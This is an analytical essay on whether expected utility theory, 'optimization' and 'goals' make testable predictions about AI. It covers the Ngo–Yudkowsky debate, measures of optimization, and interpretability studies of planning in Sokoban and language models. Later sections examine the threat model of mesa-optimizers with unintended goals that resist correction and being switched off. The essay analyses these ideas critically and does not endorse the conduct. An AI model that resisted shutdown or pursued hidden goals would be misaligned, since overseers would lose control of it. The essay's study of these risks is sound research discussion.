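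Suppose, to use invented numbers, that expected utility theory assigns each of ten familiar facts a probability of 99 per cent, and the theory of habits assigns each one 95 per cent. If the facts are independent, together they favour expected utility theory by (0.99/0.95)¹⁰, or about 1.5 to 1. A single surprising result to which expected utility theory had assigned 80 per cent and the theory of habits 10 per cent would favour expected utility theory by 8 to 1.

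Yudkowsky did not claim the kind of certainty that physicists have. If this had been a matter of thermodynamics, he said, he would have ended the debate with "Oh, that's a perpetual motion machine. You can't build one of those." Instead, he preferred to say how things looked to him and to watch for a "miracle", meaning any unexpected development that might save us. When Ngo pressed him, he put the chance of being saved by one at less than 10 per cent, partly because people seemed so badly prepared to take advantage of it. Physicists had come to trust the ban on perpetual motion in one field after another. Yudkowsky's concession therefore leaves his theory well short of the precedent that most helps his side, and less than 10 per cent is still a confident estimate for a theory in that position.

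### A piece of mathematics or a metaphor

Yudkowsky asked for a new prediction that had come from the notion of probability. Ngo suggested most applications of the central limit theorem, which explains why the average of many independent quantities tends to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky said that by this standard he could count every algorithm that uses expected utility as a success for the theory. He thought that claim would be too easy to make, and irrelevant to whether such calculations occur inside an AI.

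Yudkowsky developed the point in a later comment. Newton's theory of gravity is a claim about the world, and astronomers used it to predict the existence of Neptune. Probability theory is mathematics, so it would be a mistake to expect a similar prediction from it. The useful question for Newton was whether the planets moved as his particular equations described, not whether he could prove that calculus was powerful enough to describe them. Yudkowsky thought Ngo should similarly ask how we know that some real thing resembles the abstraction, rather than whether the abstraction is impressive.

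This distinction is correct, and it clarifies what Yudkowsky has to show without making it easier to show. Nobody disputes the theorems of expected utility theory, but there is dispute over his claim that very capable AIs will resemble what the theorems describe. Like Newton's claims, it is a claim about the world.

Ngo replied that they first had to ask whether the abstraction had a definite meaning outside the artificial problems in which people had defined it. A bet on a die is such a problem, with the outcomes, probabilities and payoffs all given. If a gambler wins £12 on a six and nothing otherwise, the bet is worth £2 on average, and a gambler who cares only about average winnings should pay up to £2 for it. For an AI that writes software, someone has to decide what counts as an outcome and which of the AI's actions count as choices. In the dialogue, Ngo had asked what a utility function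 is defined over, and Yudkowsky had answered that people would understand the concept better after practising on dozens of examples of agents whose inconsistent choices lose them money.

Ngo said that being asked how expected utility theory was wrong about AI felt like being asked how fluid dynamics was wrong about the economy. Money flows, and markets can be turbulent, but nobody has said what corresponds to the density or pressure of the fluid. Until someone does, the equations make no predictions about the economy that could be wrong. Ngo admitted he was exaggerating, since he thought there was something very important in the idea of consequentialism, but he wanted evidence that it was more than an "evocative metaphor". He gave cultural evolution as an intermediate case. Ideas do spread and change, but calling this "evolution" doesn't guarantee that what biologists know about evolution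 will hold for a culture shaped by AIs.

Ngo saw a successful prediction as a way to check that a concept was definite enough to be wrong. He compared asking for predictions to asking people to bet on their beliefs. He didn't mind Yudkowsky trusting his own intuitions, but he also wanted predictions because people who didn't share those intuitions needed some other reason to believe him.

A commenter called dxu thought that Ngo was looking for a shortcut. Physicists now derive the conservation of energy from the fact that the laws of physics don't change over time, so a critic of the principle would have to find a fault in that derivation, not just complain that the principle had made too few new predictions. Critics of Yudkowsky, dxu argued, should likewise explain where AI differs from the theory and why the difference matters. Ngo answered that this put the burden of proof in the wrong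 place. There are also grand theories linking advanced AI to capitalism, symbolic logic and cultural evolution, and we can't accept all of them until somebody refutes them. He seems right. Physicists also relied on measurements like Joule's for decades before they had the derivation that dxu described.

### Wasteful cycles in bacteria

The AI researcher John Wentworth gave Ngo something closer to what he wanted. Bacteria can often turn substance A into substance B and back, which is useful because sometimes A is plentiful and sometimes B is. If running both reactions at once would waste energy, we can guess that the cell will shut one down. Wentworth extended this guess to any number of reactions. He predicted that at any given time we can assign a value to each substance in a cell, including the molecules that carry its energy, such that the cell suppresses every reaction whose ingredients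 are worth more than its products.

The rule needs one addition, because giving everything a value of zero would satisfy it no matter what the cell did. We have to require that energy be worth something. Let a unit of energy be worth 1, and suppose that the cell has three reactions:

1. A + 2 units of energy → B
2. B → C + 1 unit of energy
3. C → A

If the cell runs all three reactions equally, the ingredients add up to A, B, C and 2 units of energy, and the products add up to A, B, C and 1 unit. Whatever values we choose for A, B and C, the ingredients are worth 1 unit of energy more than the products. At least one reaction must lose value, so no consistent set of values exists and the cell has broken Wentworth's rule. If the cell shuts down one reaction, we can find values that work. Which reaction it shuts down depends on what it needs.

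| Reaction | A plentiful, C needed (A = 0, B = 2, C = 1) | C plentiful, A needed (A = 1, B = 2, C = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A + 2 energy → B | 2 in, 2 out: may run | 3 in, 2 out: suppress |
| B → C + 1 energy | 2 in, 2 out: may run | 2 in, 2 out: may run |
| C → A | 1 in, 0 out: suppress | 1 in, 1 out: may run |

Farkas's lemma, a standard theorem about inequalities, extends this to any set of reactions. Consistent values exist unless some combination of the running reactions has no net effect except to use up energy. Wentworth is therefore in effect predicting that cells avoid all such combinations, including hard-to-spot ones that involve dozens of reactions.

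We can reach the same prediction without expected utility theory. If a useless loop slows a bacterium's growth by 1 per cent, a mutant without the loop will take over the population in about 1,000 generations, as calculated earlier. Wentworth more or less accepted this, writing that his predictions were "quite trivial" once one understood the theory, since they amounted only to the claim that organisms don't waste resources. By the third test, then, most of the prediction comes from natural selection. The system of values is still useful for searching a complicated cell for waste.

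Wentworth also sketched a prediction that relies more on the "expected" part of the theory. Suppose a unit of stored fat is worth 8 to an animal in a harsh winter and nothing in a mild one. If the animal behaves now as though the unit were worth 2, it is in effect giving the harsh winter a weight of one quarter. Wentworth predicted that the animal's other stores would imply the same weight. This prediction goes further beyond common sense, but he said he had worked it out less fully.

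Wentworth had seen no experiments on either prediction, and nobody in the discussion mentioned any. But biochemists had known for decades about loops that burn energy, which they call futile cycles. In slowly growing cultures of the bacterium *E. coli*, one enzyme converts phosphoenolpyruvate into oxaloacetate while another uses energy to convert it back. Taken strictly, Wentworth's first prediction is therefore false. He had allowed for occasional exceptions, and expected many in cell signalling networks, where burning energy can help a cell respond quickly. But he expected few in metabolism, where this loop occurs.

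### Explaining anomalies away

Wentworth said if his prediction failed in some case, biologists would probably find that the cell was spending the energy on something useful that nobody had understood. Another commenter objected that this made it sound as if no result could count against the theory. Wentworth answered that he meant it as a further prediction. If biologists investigated an exception and found nothing new going on, that would be "a very big strike against expected utility theory".

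The commenter Vaniver defended this way of reasoning with an example from physics. If someone showed him an engine that seemed to beat Carnot's limit, he would look for a hidden source of energy before giving up thermodynamics, though enough such engines would eventually change his mind. Pauli reasoned similarly when he proposed an unseen particle to explain the energy missing from radioactive decay, but the particle had to carry exactly that amount every time. "Something useful" is much easier to find, because an imaginative biologist can think of a use for almost anything a cell does.

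Wentworth's answer needs an experiment that could show it is wrong. Biologists could disable one of the enzymes in a futile cycle and grow the altered bacteria alongside unaltered ones in the conditions where the cycle normally runs. If the cycle is useful, the unaltered bacteria should outcompete the altered ones, at least when their food supply changes. If the altered bacteria do better in every condition the species is likely to meet, the cycle is wasteful.

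Even if Wentworth's prediction about bacteria were fully confirmed, it would support only part of Yudkowsky's theory. Wentworth distinguished having consistent values from consequentialism, which means choosing actions by their predicted outcomes, and thought either could occur without the other. A bacterium can use its resources consistently without predicting anything, because natural selection has removed its less efficient competitors. An AI might likewise behave consistently because its developers trained it to, and this would not show that it is consequentialist. Ngo was less sure that Yudkowsky would separate the two ideas. He still called Wentworth's prediction very useful, and thought collecting more like it was among the most promising ways to resolve the disagreement.

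Another commenter suggested that the successes of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get more reward, might already count as predictions of expected utility theory. Ngo said he would have to think about it. These successes show that engineers can build on the mathematics, but they don't establish what a trained system is doing internally.

### Ngo's change of mind

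Ngo has since moved towards the view he criticized. He said so in autumn 2025, in a comment on an essay by Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, about the mathematical study of what agents are. Altair, who works on this subject, compares it with the theory of computation, which Alan Turing developed in the 1930s largely without experiments. Altair wrote that he found it hard even to think of experiments relevant to his current work.

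An anonymous critic answered that people remember the few pieces of elegant mathematics that turned out to describe the world and forget the rest. The critic added that Altair could already test a theory of agents on humans and existing AI models. Altair replied that he intended to apply his theory to real systems and would look for ways to do so once it made strong claims. After more than three years of work, he didn't yet have a theory ready to test.

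The critic had quoted an old exchange of Ngo's in which someone imagined two groups of early astronomers, one convinced that the planets follow a simple mathematical rule and the other that nature is too messy for that. The first group wrongly thought the planets move in circles, but its successors worked out how they do move. Ngo had replied that the lesson doesn't carry over to sociologists studying happiness or investors studying start-ups, who do better by experimenting than by writing elegant equations. In 2025 he wrote that his position had changed "dramatically" and that he now accepted something very close to realism about rationality. He thought people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics.

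This does not clearly support Yudkowsky's position, even though Ngo had been one of his most careful critics, because in his comment Ngo did not mention any new prediction that had come true. One can also believe that a deep science of agency is possible without believing that expected utility theory already is that science, or that an informal version of it can forecast what advanced AI will do.

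The same discussion did include a prediction that experiments apparently confirmed. Cole Wyeth, a PhD student in computer science at the University of Waterloo, had expected language models to do reasonably well at a task based on Ray Solomonoff's idealized theory of learning, which predicts how a sequence will continue by giving more weight to patterns that a short computer program could produce. He expected models to approximate this without being trained for it, using only the part of the sequence they were shown. He admitted that the connection was very loose. Unlike most of Yudkowsky's examples, this prediction was not common sense, but it concerns how well a system predicts and doesn't depend on the system having goals.

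### Biology in 1800 or in 1900

The same dispute returned in 2026 as an argument about which period of biology the study of agency resembles. Wyeth apparently wrote both *We are confused about agency* and the reply to the commenter who had compared the field with biology before Darwin. In that reply, he thought the understanding of agency is probably more formal, more complete and better unified than biology was in 1800, though he admitted he didn't know the history well enough to be sure. He wondered whether, by his own standards, he would have mistaken Lamarck's account of evolution for a well-developed theory.

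This is a better question than he acknowledged. He treated Lamarck and Darwin as contemporaries and concluded that biologists had lacked a unifying theory only briefly. But Lamarck published his main work on evolution in 1809, and Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. For those fifty years, biologists had Lamarck's single explanation of how species come to suit their surroundings, and it was largely wrong. Expected utility theory also brings many facts under one explanation, but we can't tell from that whether it is more like Lamarck's theory or Darwin's.

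The writer's opponent thought that even 1900 was too generous a date. Biologists then had Darwin's theory but knew nothing about the networks of genes that switch one another on and off. The opponent thought that people who have just made a great advance tend not to notice how many concepts they still lack. For example, a naturalist who had learned Linnaeus's system for classifying species might also have thought that biology was no longer confused.

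They also disagreed about what a better theory would look like. The critic who had brought up Einstein argued that the flaws in expected utility theory pointed to a deeper, undiscovered theory. The writer thought expected utility theory worked well for ideal agents, and saw no reason to expect an equally neat theory for agents with limited time and computing power. A third participant said that any full theory of limited agents should reduce to the theory of ideal ones as the limits disappear. The writer replied that such a theory would have to meet this condition, but that the condition was no evidence that the theory exists. But he agreed that people lack the concepts needed to make advanced AI safe.

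A theory of agency as developed as biology was in 1900 would be good enough for some kinds of prediction. Sturtevant was able to publish his genetic map in 1913 because he had fruit flies to count and a claim that the counts could contradict. Wentworth's rule is the closest equivalent in the Ngo–Yudkowsky debate, but it applies to bacteria, and nobody in the debate proposed a comparable count for AI.

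## Applying the tests to optimization

Yudkowsky had proposed a way to measure optimization long before he debated Ngo. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he scored an optimizer in bits. To use his method, we need to know which outcomes the optimizer prefers, and we need a list of all the outcomes that were possible. We count the outcomes at least as good as the one it reached, divide by the total, and take the negative logarithm to base 2:

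optimization power = −log₂(outcomes at least as good / all outcomes)

An optimizer that reaches the best of 1,024 outcomes scores −log₂(1/1,024), or 10 bits. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), reaching the second best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits because two of the eight are at least that good. Each extra bit halves the chance that a random choice would do as well.

### Desks and rooms

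The score depends on how we count the outcomes. Suppose a robot delivers a parcel to the director's desk in a building with 1,024 desks in 16 rooms. The director's desk is the only one in its room. If we count desks, the robot has reached the best of 1,024 outcomes and scores 10 bits. If we count rooms, it has reached the best of 16 and scores 4 bits for the same delivery.

Regrouping the outcomes doesn't always change the score. If every room had 64 desks and any desk in the right room were good enough, 64 of the 1,024 outcomes would qualify, and the score would again be 4 bits. The two counts differ in the director's case because the rooms hold different numbers of desks, and Yudkowsky's formula doesn't determine whether each desk or each room should have equal weight.

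Yudkowsky also describes the score as the improbability of the result if no optimizer had been at work, so we could weight each outcome by how likely it would have been in that case. But then we have to decide what would have happened without the optimizer. If the robot would have wandered at random and had a 1 in 50 chance of leaving the parcel with the director, it scores 5.6 bits. If it would have stayed at the front door, the parcel could not have reached the director, and the score is infinite.

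Another difficulty is that any outcome can be called optimized if we choose the optimizer's preferences after seeing it. Yudkowsky imagines tossing a coin 30 times. Whatever sequence comes up, someone could credit it to a mind that wanted exactly that sequence and so had 30 bits of optimization power. He answers that positing a mind has to make the observations shorter to describe. Here, specifying what the mind wants takes 30 bits and saves 30 bits in describing the tosses, so the description gets no shorter. If the same sequence came up three times in a row, the same 30 bits would save 90. Even then, Yudkowsky would posit a mind only if no simpler description worked, such as that the coin repeats itself.

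One commenter noticed that a high score can still be evidence that no optimizer was present. If any optimizer would have achieved at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits suggests that there wasn't one, even though only one random result in 1,024 would be as good. We therefore also need to know how well an optimizer would have done before we can treat the score as evidence.

The obvious second measure of optimization, the average value of what someone achieves, doesn't settle how to count optimization, because it can rank two optimizers differently from bits. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely and are worth 0, 9 and 10. Ann always gets the 9, which scores 0.58 bits. Bob gets the 10 half the time and the 0 half the time, for an average of 0.79 bits. Bob is the stronger optimizer in bits, but his outcomes are worth 5 on average and Ann's are worth 9. Different ways of measuring temperature,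 by contrast, eventually agreed. Even when mercury and alcohol thermometers gave different numbers for a lukewarm bath, they agreed on which of two baths was hotter.

Yudkowsky accepted that nobody can calculate exact scores for most real problems and offered the idea as a standard to aim at. It works well enough when people already agree on the list of outcomes, such as the positions in a board game, but nobody has such a list for everything an advanced AI might do to the world. In *Defining optimization*, the research group Dovetail still lists finding a formal definition as one of its core research problems.

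### A bowl, a thermostat and a tree

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any configuration in a large set, its basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target configurations, despite disturbances along the way. An experimenter can test a system against this definition by disturbing it.

A ball in a bowl qualifies. Wherever we release it, it rolls to the bottom, even if we push it on the way. But it can overcome very few kinds of disturbance. A ledge in its path would stop it short of the bottom, and a cube in its place would also stop short.

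A thermostat also qualifies, if we count the heater and the house as part of the system. With the dial at 20 °C, it warms a cold house to that temperature and does so again after someone opens a window. It fails if someone holds a candle under the sensor. We can give it a new target by turning the dial, a property Flint calls retargetability. To make the ball settle somewhere else, we would have to reshape the bowl.

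A tree grows towards its full size from a seed or a sapling. It keeps growing if we cut off a branch, and may sprout again if we cut it down at the base. Flint points out that we can't divide a tree into a part that optimizes and a part being optimized, as we can with a robot and the vase it is moving.

The definition excludes some systems, such as satellites and colliding billiard balls. A satellite goes into a new orbit when we nudge it and never returns to the old one. If we move one of the billiard balls, they come to rest in a different arrangement. An experimenter can test the claim that a system optimizes for a particular target by disturbing the system. If it settles somewhere else, that refutes the claim.

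We can refute one of Flint's claims this way. He describes a short program that finds the square root of 2 by starting with a guess and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce the error. He writes that the program will still reach 1.414 if we change the guess to any other number while it is running. With the code he gives, this works if we change the guess to 5, but changing it to −1 leads to −1.414, and changing it to 100 makes the guesses grow until the program fails. The program's basin of attraction is therefore smaller than he claims.

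Flint stresses that every basin has an edge, and this matters for predictions about AI. A developer who has watched an AI get round a hundred kinds of obstacle knows that those obstacles lie inside its basin, but not whether an attempt to switch it off does too. A robot may put a vase back every time someone moves it, yet stop for good when someone cuts a single wire. Flint notes that systems with a clear division between the optimizer and its object may well withstand changes to the object but not to the optimizer.

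His definition doesn't settle how to measure optimization either. He imagines adding a robot that makes sure the ball reaches the bottom of its valley. When nothing goes wrong, the ball ends up where it would have gone anyway, so the number of bits is the same, but the system can now get past a barrier. Robustness is therefore a different quantity from bits, and measuring it requires deciding how many kinds of disturbance there are, much like deciding whether to count desks or rooms.

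### Bottle caps and livers

The AI researcher Daniel Filan thinks that we can't define optimization by its effects alone. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), he considers definitions under which a thing optimizes a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the thing were missing or did something random. A bottle cap would then count as an optimizer, because it keeps far more water in the bottle than a loose cap or no cap would. But the cap is just a rigid object, and its designer did any optimizing. Filan gives Demski at least half the credit for this example.

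He admits that Yudkowsky's rules exclude the cap, because "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description than one involving optimization. So he adds a case that is harder to dismiss, his own liver. It is complicated, and without it he couldn't earn money, so his bank balance would be much lower. It still seems wrong to say that his liver is optimizing his bank balance.

Flint deals with the cap easily, because the water only stays inside the bottle where it started, and a drop placed outside doesn't go back in. His answer about the liver is less satisfying. He says that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that asking which part does the optimizing is like asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. This is consistent, but people who worry about AI want to know whether an AI would keep pursuing a target after the company using it had stopped,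 and for that they have to separate what the AI contributes from what the company contributes.

Definitions based on effects can also miss real optimizers, as Filan argues in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. He adapts a type of philosophical thought experiment in which someone freely chooses to do what they would have ended up doing anyway. Suppose a chess program plays brilliantly while an equally good program is ready to replace it. Removing the first program would not make the results worse, so by this kind of definition it isn't optimizing, although it plainly is.

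Filan wanted a definition that people could apply by looking at how a system works, without having to run a dangerous system. In a later review of his post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed one.

### Three meanings of one word

The fourth test asks whether a concept names a role or a hidden cause. "Optimization" can name either, because people who discuss AI use the word for at least three things:

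- Training, in which an algorithm adjusts a network over and over to improve its score on some task.
- Robust behaviour, in which a system reaches a target despite disturbances. This is Flint's sense.
- Internal search, in which the trained network itself compares possible plans or answers by some standard and picks one that does well.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues, introduced the word "mesa-optimizer" for a network that carries out internal search. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger discussed how such a network's goals could differ from the ones its developers used to select it.

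Developers write the training algorithm and can read it, so training involves no hidden cause. Robust behaviour is a role that very different mechanisms can fill. The claim that a system searches internally is about a hidden mechanism, and it may be false even if the system behaves just as a searching system would.

Robust behavior, training and search don't guarantee one another. A thermostat behaves robustly without training or search. A face-recognition network is trained but doesn't steer anything towards a target. Hand-written chess programs search without any training.

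In *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024), Turner complains that people switch between such meanings without noticing. For example, "objective" can mean the score that an algorithm uses in training or something that strongly controls an AI's choices. Someone might reason that training optimizes a language model to predict text, that the model is therefore an optimizer, and that it will want more computers so that it can predict text better. That conclusion requires the model to do internal search, but the premise only describes how it was trained. Turner thinks that much of the case for accidental catastrophe "comes down to a set of subtle word games", and he estimates that he lost about 3,000 hours to them.

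Commenters largely agreed with Turner about the words but not about how much they mattered in this case. One defended an argument by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, saying it would still hold if "reward" were replaced with "thing that resulted in reinforcement". Turner disagreed because he thought that without the word "reward" it would be harder to justify singling out particular long-term goals that an AI might acquire. Another commenter wanted people to stop using "optimize" and instead describe the feedback loop's steps, where it operates, and whether it keeps having the same effect. Such a description is a good way to find out whether an argument depends on the word.

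### A network that plans

Researchers can investigate whether trained networks search internally, and the clearest results come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no planning procedure.

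They looked for three kinds of evidence:

1. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the network's future moves from its internal activity. For each square, one kind of probe predicted whether the network would later push a box off it, and in which direction. The probes did far better than others that saw only the board.
2. They watched these predictions change before the network acted. Routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network dropped some that were blocked. When the researchers made it stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, its plans improved during the wait.
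3. They altered the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and added signals to the network's activity that marked the short route as unused and the start of the long one as used. They did this in 200 levels where the choice was the player's own path and in 200 where it was a box's path.

The table gives the percentage of levels that the network then solved by the long route. The control signals came from probes that the researchers had set at random.

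| Signal | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's path, real probes | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Player's path, random probes | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's path, real probes | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's path, random probes | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The random probes gave very uneven results for the player's path, so the clearest comparison is for boxes at layer 3, where the real signals worked 80.6 per cent of the time and the random ones 4.1 per cent. This is much stronger evidence than good play would be, because the behaviour changed when the researchers changed the plan.

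*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) had already found that a similar network's plan predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead. The network sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then worked out much of the mechanism. In 59 of the network's 96 channels, activity on a square stands for a future move from that square. Learned connections extend a path one square at a time. When a path reaches a wall or other obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps. Competing paths suppress each other until one wins. Wiping the stored contents of the 59 channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37.

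Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers exist, and that the internal standard of the network they studied differs from the standard used to train it. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, but the activity along a path doesn't reflect the path's length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because a shorter path finishes connecting first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes. Their evidence that the network makes plans is very good, but their evidence that it assigns values to plans is less direct, since it rests on a resemblance between the channels and the value functions engineers use.

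### Rhymes and articles

Researchers have found less planning in language models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a strict standard, under which a model plans only if something inside it represents a later word, causes the model to produce that word, and shapes the words in between so that they lead up to it. In their simplest test, models complete "Someone who handles financial records is", and a model that is going to write "accountant" has to choose "an" first.

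The researchers tested Qwen-3 models of different sizes. The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it, and the two smallest always chose "a". When the researchers switched off the features that represented words like "accountant", the models chose "an" less often. When they amplified those features in cases that a model had got wrong, the model did much better.

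Rhyming couplets were harder for the models. The researchers could steer the largest model to a new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, but it did little to adapt the rest of the line to that rhyme. Earlier work by Jack Lindsey and colleagues had found more planning in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which changed the words before a rhyme to suit a new one. Hanna and Ameisen concluded that the Qwen-3 models had learned separate mechanisms for separate tasks, with no general planner.

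*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows how easily a researcher could overestimate planning. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they studied, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B this changed the rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time, although with only five pairs of prompts the true figure could be anywhere from 48 to 78. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect. Those two models carried the information at the line break but didn't use it there, and continued to rely on the last word of the first line.

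These models are small by current standards, so the results don't show how much planning larger models do. The results also cover only planning that a model doesn't write down. Many current models reason in words before they act, and the text shows them comparing options. Taufeeque and colleagues still regard it as an open question whether such models optimize for a goal internally.

### Do the steps still connect?

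Barnett and Gillen's argument for catastrophe looks different once we specify which kind of optimization each step requires.

| Step | Kind of optimization it needs |
|---|---|
| Developers select networks that succeed at hard and varied tasks | Training |
| These networks reach outcomes despite new obstacles | Robust behaviour |
| They do this by comparing plans by their predicted results | Internal search |
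| The standard they use is not the one their developers intended | Internal search |
| They resist correction and being switched off | Robust behaviour over a much wider range |

The steps can still connect, but each connection is now a separate empirical claim. The inference from training to robust behaviour is the easiest to accept, because developers can give a network new obstacles and see what it does. The inference from robust behaviour to internal search is weaker. Training can produce search, as it did in the Sokoban network, but thermostats and trees behave robustly without it.

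*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a searching network might use the wrong standard because its standard has to agree with the training score only on the training data. If every dog in a set of training pictures is white, a network can score perfectly by treating white animals as dogs. The Sokoban network also supports this argument, since its developers penalized it for every step and it doesn't count steps. But that difference is harmless, and it doesn't show how often such differences would be dangerous.

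The last step, to the catastrophic conclusion, also requires an AI to make plans about the world that contains its developers. The Sokoban network comes from training, behaves robustly, searches internally and uses a standard that nobody intended, but it threatens no one because its plans consist only of moves on a board and don't involve the people who could switch it off.

We can test which part of the argument supports its predictions by removing the assumption of internal search. Suppose we know only that an AI gets round the obstacles it met in training and others like them. We then have little reason to expect it to resist being switched off, just as we have little reason to expect the robot with the vase to protect its own wires. We do have a reason if we also assume that the AI searches internally and knows about the world. A system that compares plans by their predicted results could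 work out that it won't reach its target if someone switches it off, even if nobody ever tried to switch it off during training. The most alarming prediction, that an AI will resist being switched off, therefore depends on the claim about a hidden mechanism, and arguments that only establish robust behaviour don't support it.

### The reply that they come together

A defender can accept these distinctions and still argue that the three kinds of optimization occur together in any sufficiently capable system. When "gene" split into several meanings, the old inferences failed only where those meanings referred to different things. If training for hard tasks nearly always produces robust behaviour, and does so by producing internal search, then the shift between meanings that Turner criticizes would rarely lead to a false conclusion about advanced AI.

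*Institutional AI* (2026) argues that three pressures together make internal search likely in capable systems. One is that training favours compact solutions, and a short search procedure can generate very complicated behaviour. In Sokoban, for example, a player and four boxes can occupy about 38 million different arrangements on an empty 8 by 8 board, and every new layout of walls and targets would need its own list of correct moves. A network can't memorize all those moves, but one rule for extending paths works on every board. Another pressure is that some tasks require planning, so a network that searches will do better at them.

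The evidence partly supports this reply. Nobody built planning into the Sokoban network, and Bush and colleagues also found signs of it in a network with a different design and in one that played a small version of Pac-Man. In the Qwen-3 models, planning increased with size. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may increase it further. When a model learns by predicting human text, the text supplies the correct "an" even if the model predicted the wrong word. A model that learns from the results of its own actions has to continue from its earlier choices, so planning helps it more.

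But Hanna and Ameisen also think that planning is hard for a network to learn, and that training may produce it only after simpler improvements run out. This counts against the argument from compactness. The separate mechanisms they found look more like a collection of learned habits than one general search procedure. Size alone doesn't produce planning either, since Llama-3.1-70B didn't use a plan at the line break and the much smaller Gemma-3-27B did. Researchers chose to look inside the Sokoban network because it already behaved as though it planned, so we can't treat it as typical of trained networks.

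Researchers could test the reply directly by adapting one of the Sokoban experiments. During training, Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network after every million moves for the first 50 million. For each copy, they measured how well probes could read its plans and how many more of 1,000 levels it solved when given five steps to think. The two measures rose together. A similar study could compare language models of increasing ability, measuring how well each one copes with obstacles unlike any in its training and how much its success depends on plans that researchers can find and alter.

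## Applying the tests to goals

In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to define the pursuit of a goal without mentioning minds. By their definition, a system pursues a goal when feedback from the goal controls its behaviour, so that it keeps correcting the gap between its position and the goal. This includes a torpedo that homes in on a ship, but excludes a clock, whose hands aren't moving towards any final position, and a snake that strikes too fast to correct its aim.

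The philosopher Israel Scheffler objected in 1959 that the goal may be absent. A cat can crouch for an hour beside a mousehole with no mouse in it. The cat is obviously waiting for a mouse, but feedback can't explain its behavior because there is no mouse to send it signals. We could say that the cat has an idea of a mouse, but that explanation relies on a mind, which the feedback account was meant to leave out.

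The philosopher Ernest Nagel looked for goals in patterns of behaviour. He considered a system to be directed towards a state if it can reach that state in different ways (plasticity) and compensates for disturbances (persistence). One of his examples was the water in human blood. If there is too much, the kidneys remove more, and if there is too little, water moves in from other tissues. A pendulum settling to rest would also meet both conditions, so Nagel added that the disturbance and the correction must be able to vary independently. In a pendulum they can't, because the size of the swing determines the force that pulls it back. Alex Flint's definition of an optimizing system resembles Nagel's but lacks this condition, so it includes a ball in a bowl.

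Daniel McShea's *Machine wanting* (2013) proposes a physical structure that could produce persistence and plasticity. McShea thinks every goal-directed system consists of a small entity moving inside a larger field, which directs the entity loosely enough for it to stray and return. A bacterium swimming towards sugar fits this well, with the spreading sugar as the field. For human wants, he suggests a field in the brain, which would also explain the case of the empty mousehole. He argues that a machine running on pure logic would never want anything, though an ordinary computer might be able to simulate the field. His proposal makes "goal" a cause concept, and finding a persistent and plastic system with no such field would refute it.

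### The same argument in biology

Biologists are having a similar dispute about whether all living things have agency. The July 2026 Quanta Magazine essay *Is Life Just Different?* describes both sides. James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne wrote in 2025 that biological agency is "a concept without a research program". They think biologists who use the concept either rename something familiar, such as an organism's ability to respond differently in different conditions, or invoke a power that, like vital force, explains nothing. Saying that a hare escaped from a fox "because of its agency" doesn't explain how it escaped.

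Sonia Sultan, whose work they criticized, replies that she doesn't mean anything mysterious by agency. She and her colleagues define it as a living system's capacity to help maintain itself by regulating its structure and activities in response to the conditions it meets. She considers the existence of agency a testable hypothesis. Her definition describes a role rather than a hidden force, but it is hard to imagine a living thing that wouldn't satisfy it. The philosopher Samir Okasha suspects that "agency" is often just a fancy word for flexible behaviour. Henry Potter is more hopeful about the concept, but thinks biologists first need ways to measure its different dimensions.

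### A goal for every behaviour

The claim that an AI has a goal can be just as empty. Suppose an AI has an apple and £10, and it gets two chances in a row to pay £1 to swap an apple for a banana or a banana for an apple. It swaps both times and ends up with an apple and £8.

Swapping and then swapping again looks senseless, but we can still describe the AI as maximizing utility if we let utility depend on the whole history of what it does. We give "swap, then swap" a utility of 1 and every other history a utility of 0. We could do the same for anything else the AI might have done, so the claim that it maximizes some utility function rules out no behavior.

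Even if we insist that utility depends only on what the AI holds at the end, we can't rule anything out, because the AI might prefer having £8 to having £10. We also have to assume that it prefers more money to less when it has the same fruit.

| What the AI does | What it ends with | If any utility over histories is allowed | If only final holdings count and more money is better |
|---|---|---|---|
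| Keeps, then keeps | Apple, £10 | Possible | Possible |
| Keeps, then swaps | Banana, £9 | Possible | Possible |
| Swaps, then keeps | Banana, £9 | Possible | Possible |
| Swaps, then swaps | Apple, £8 | Possible | Ruled out |

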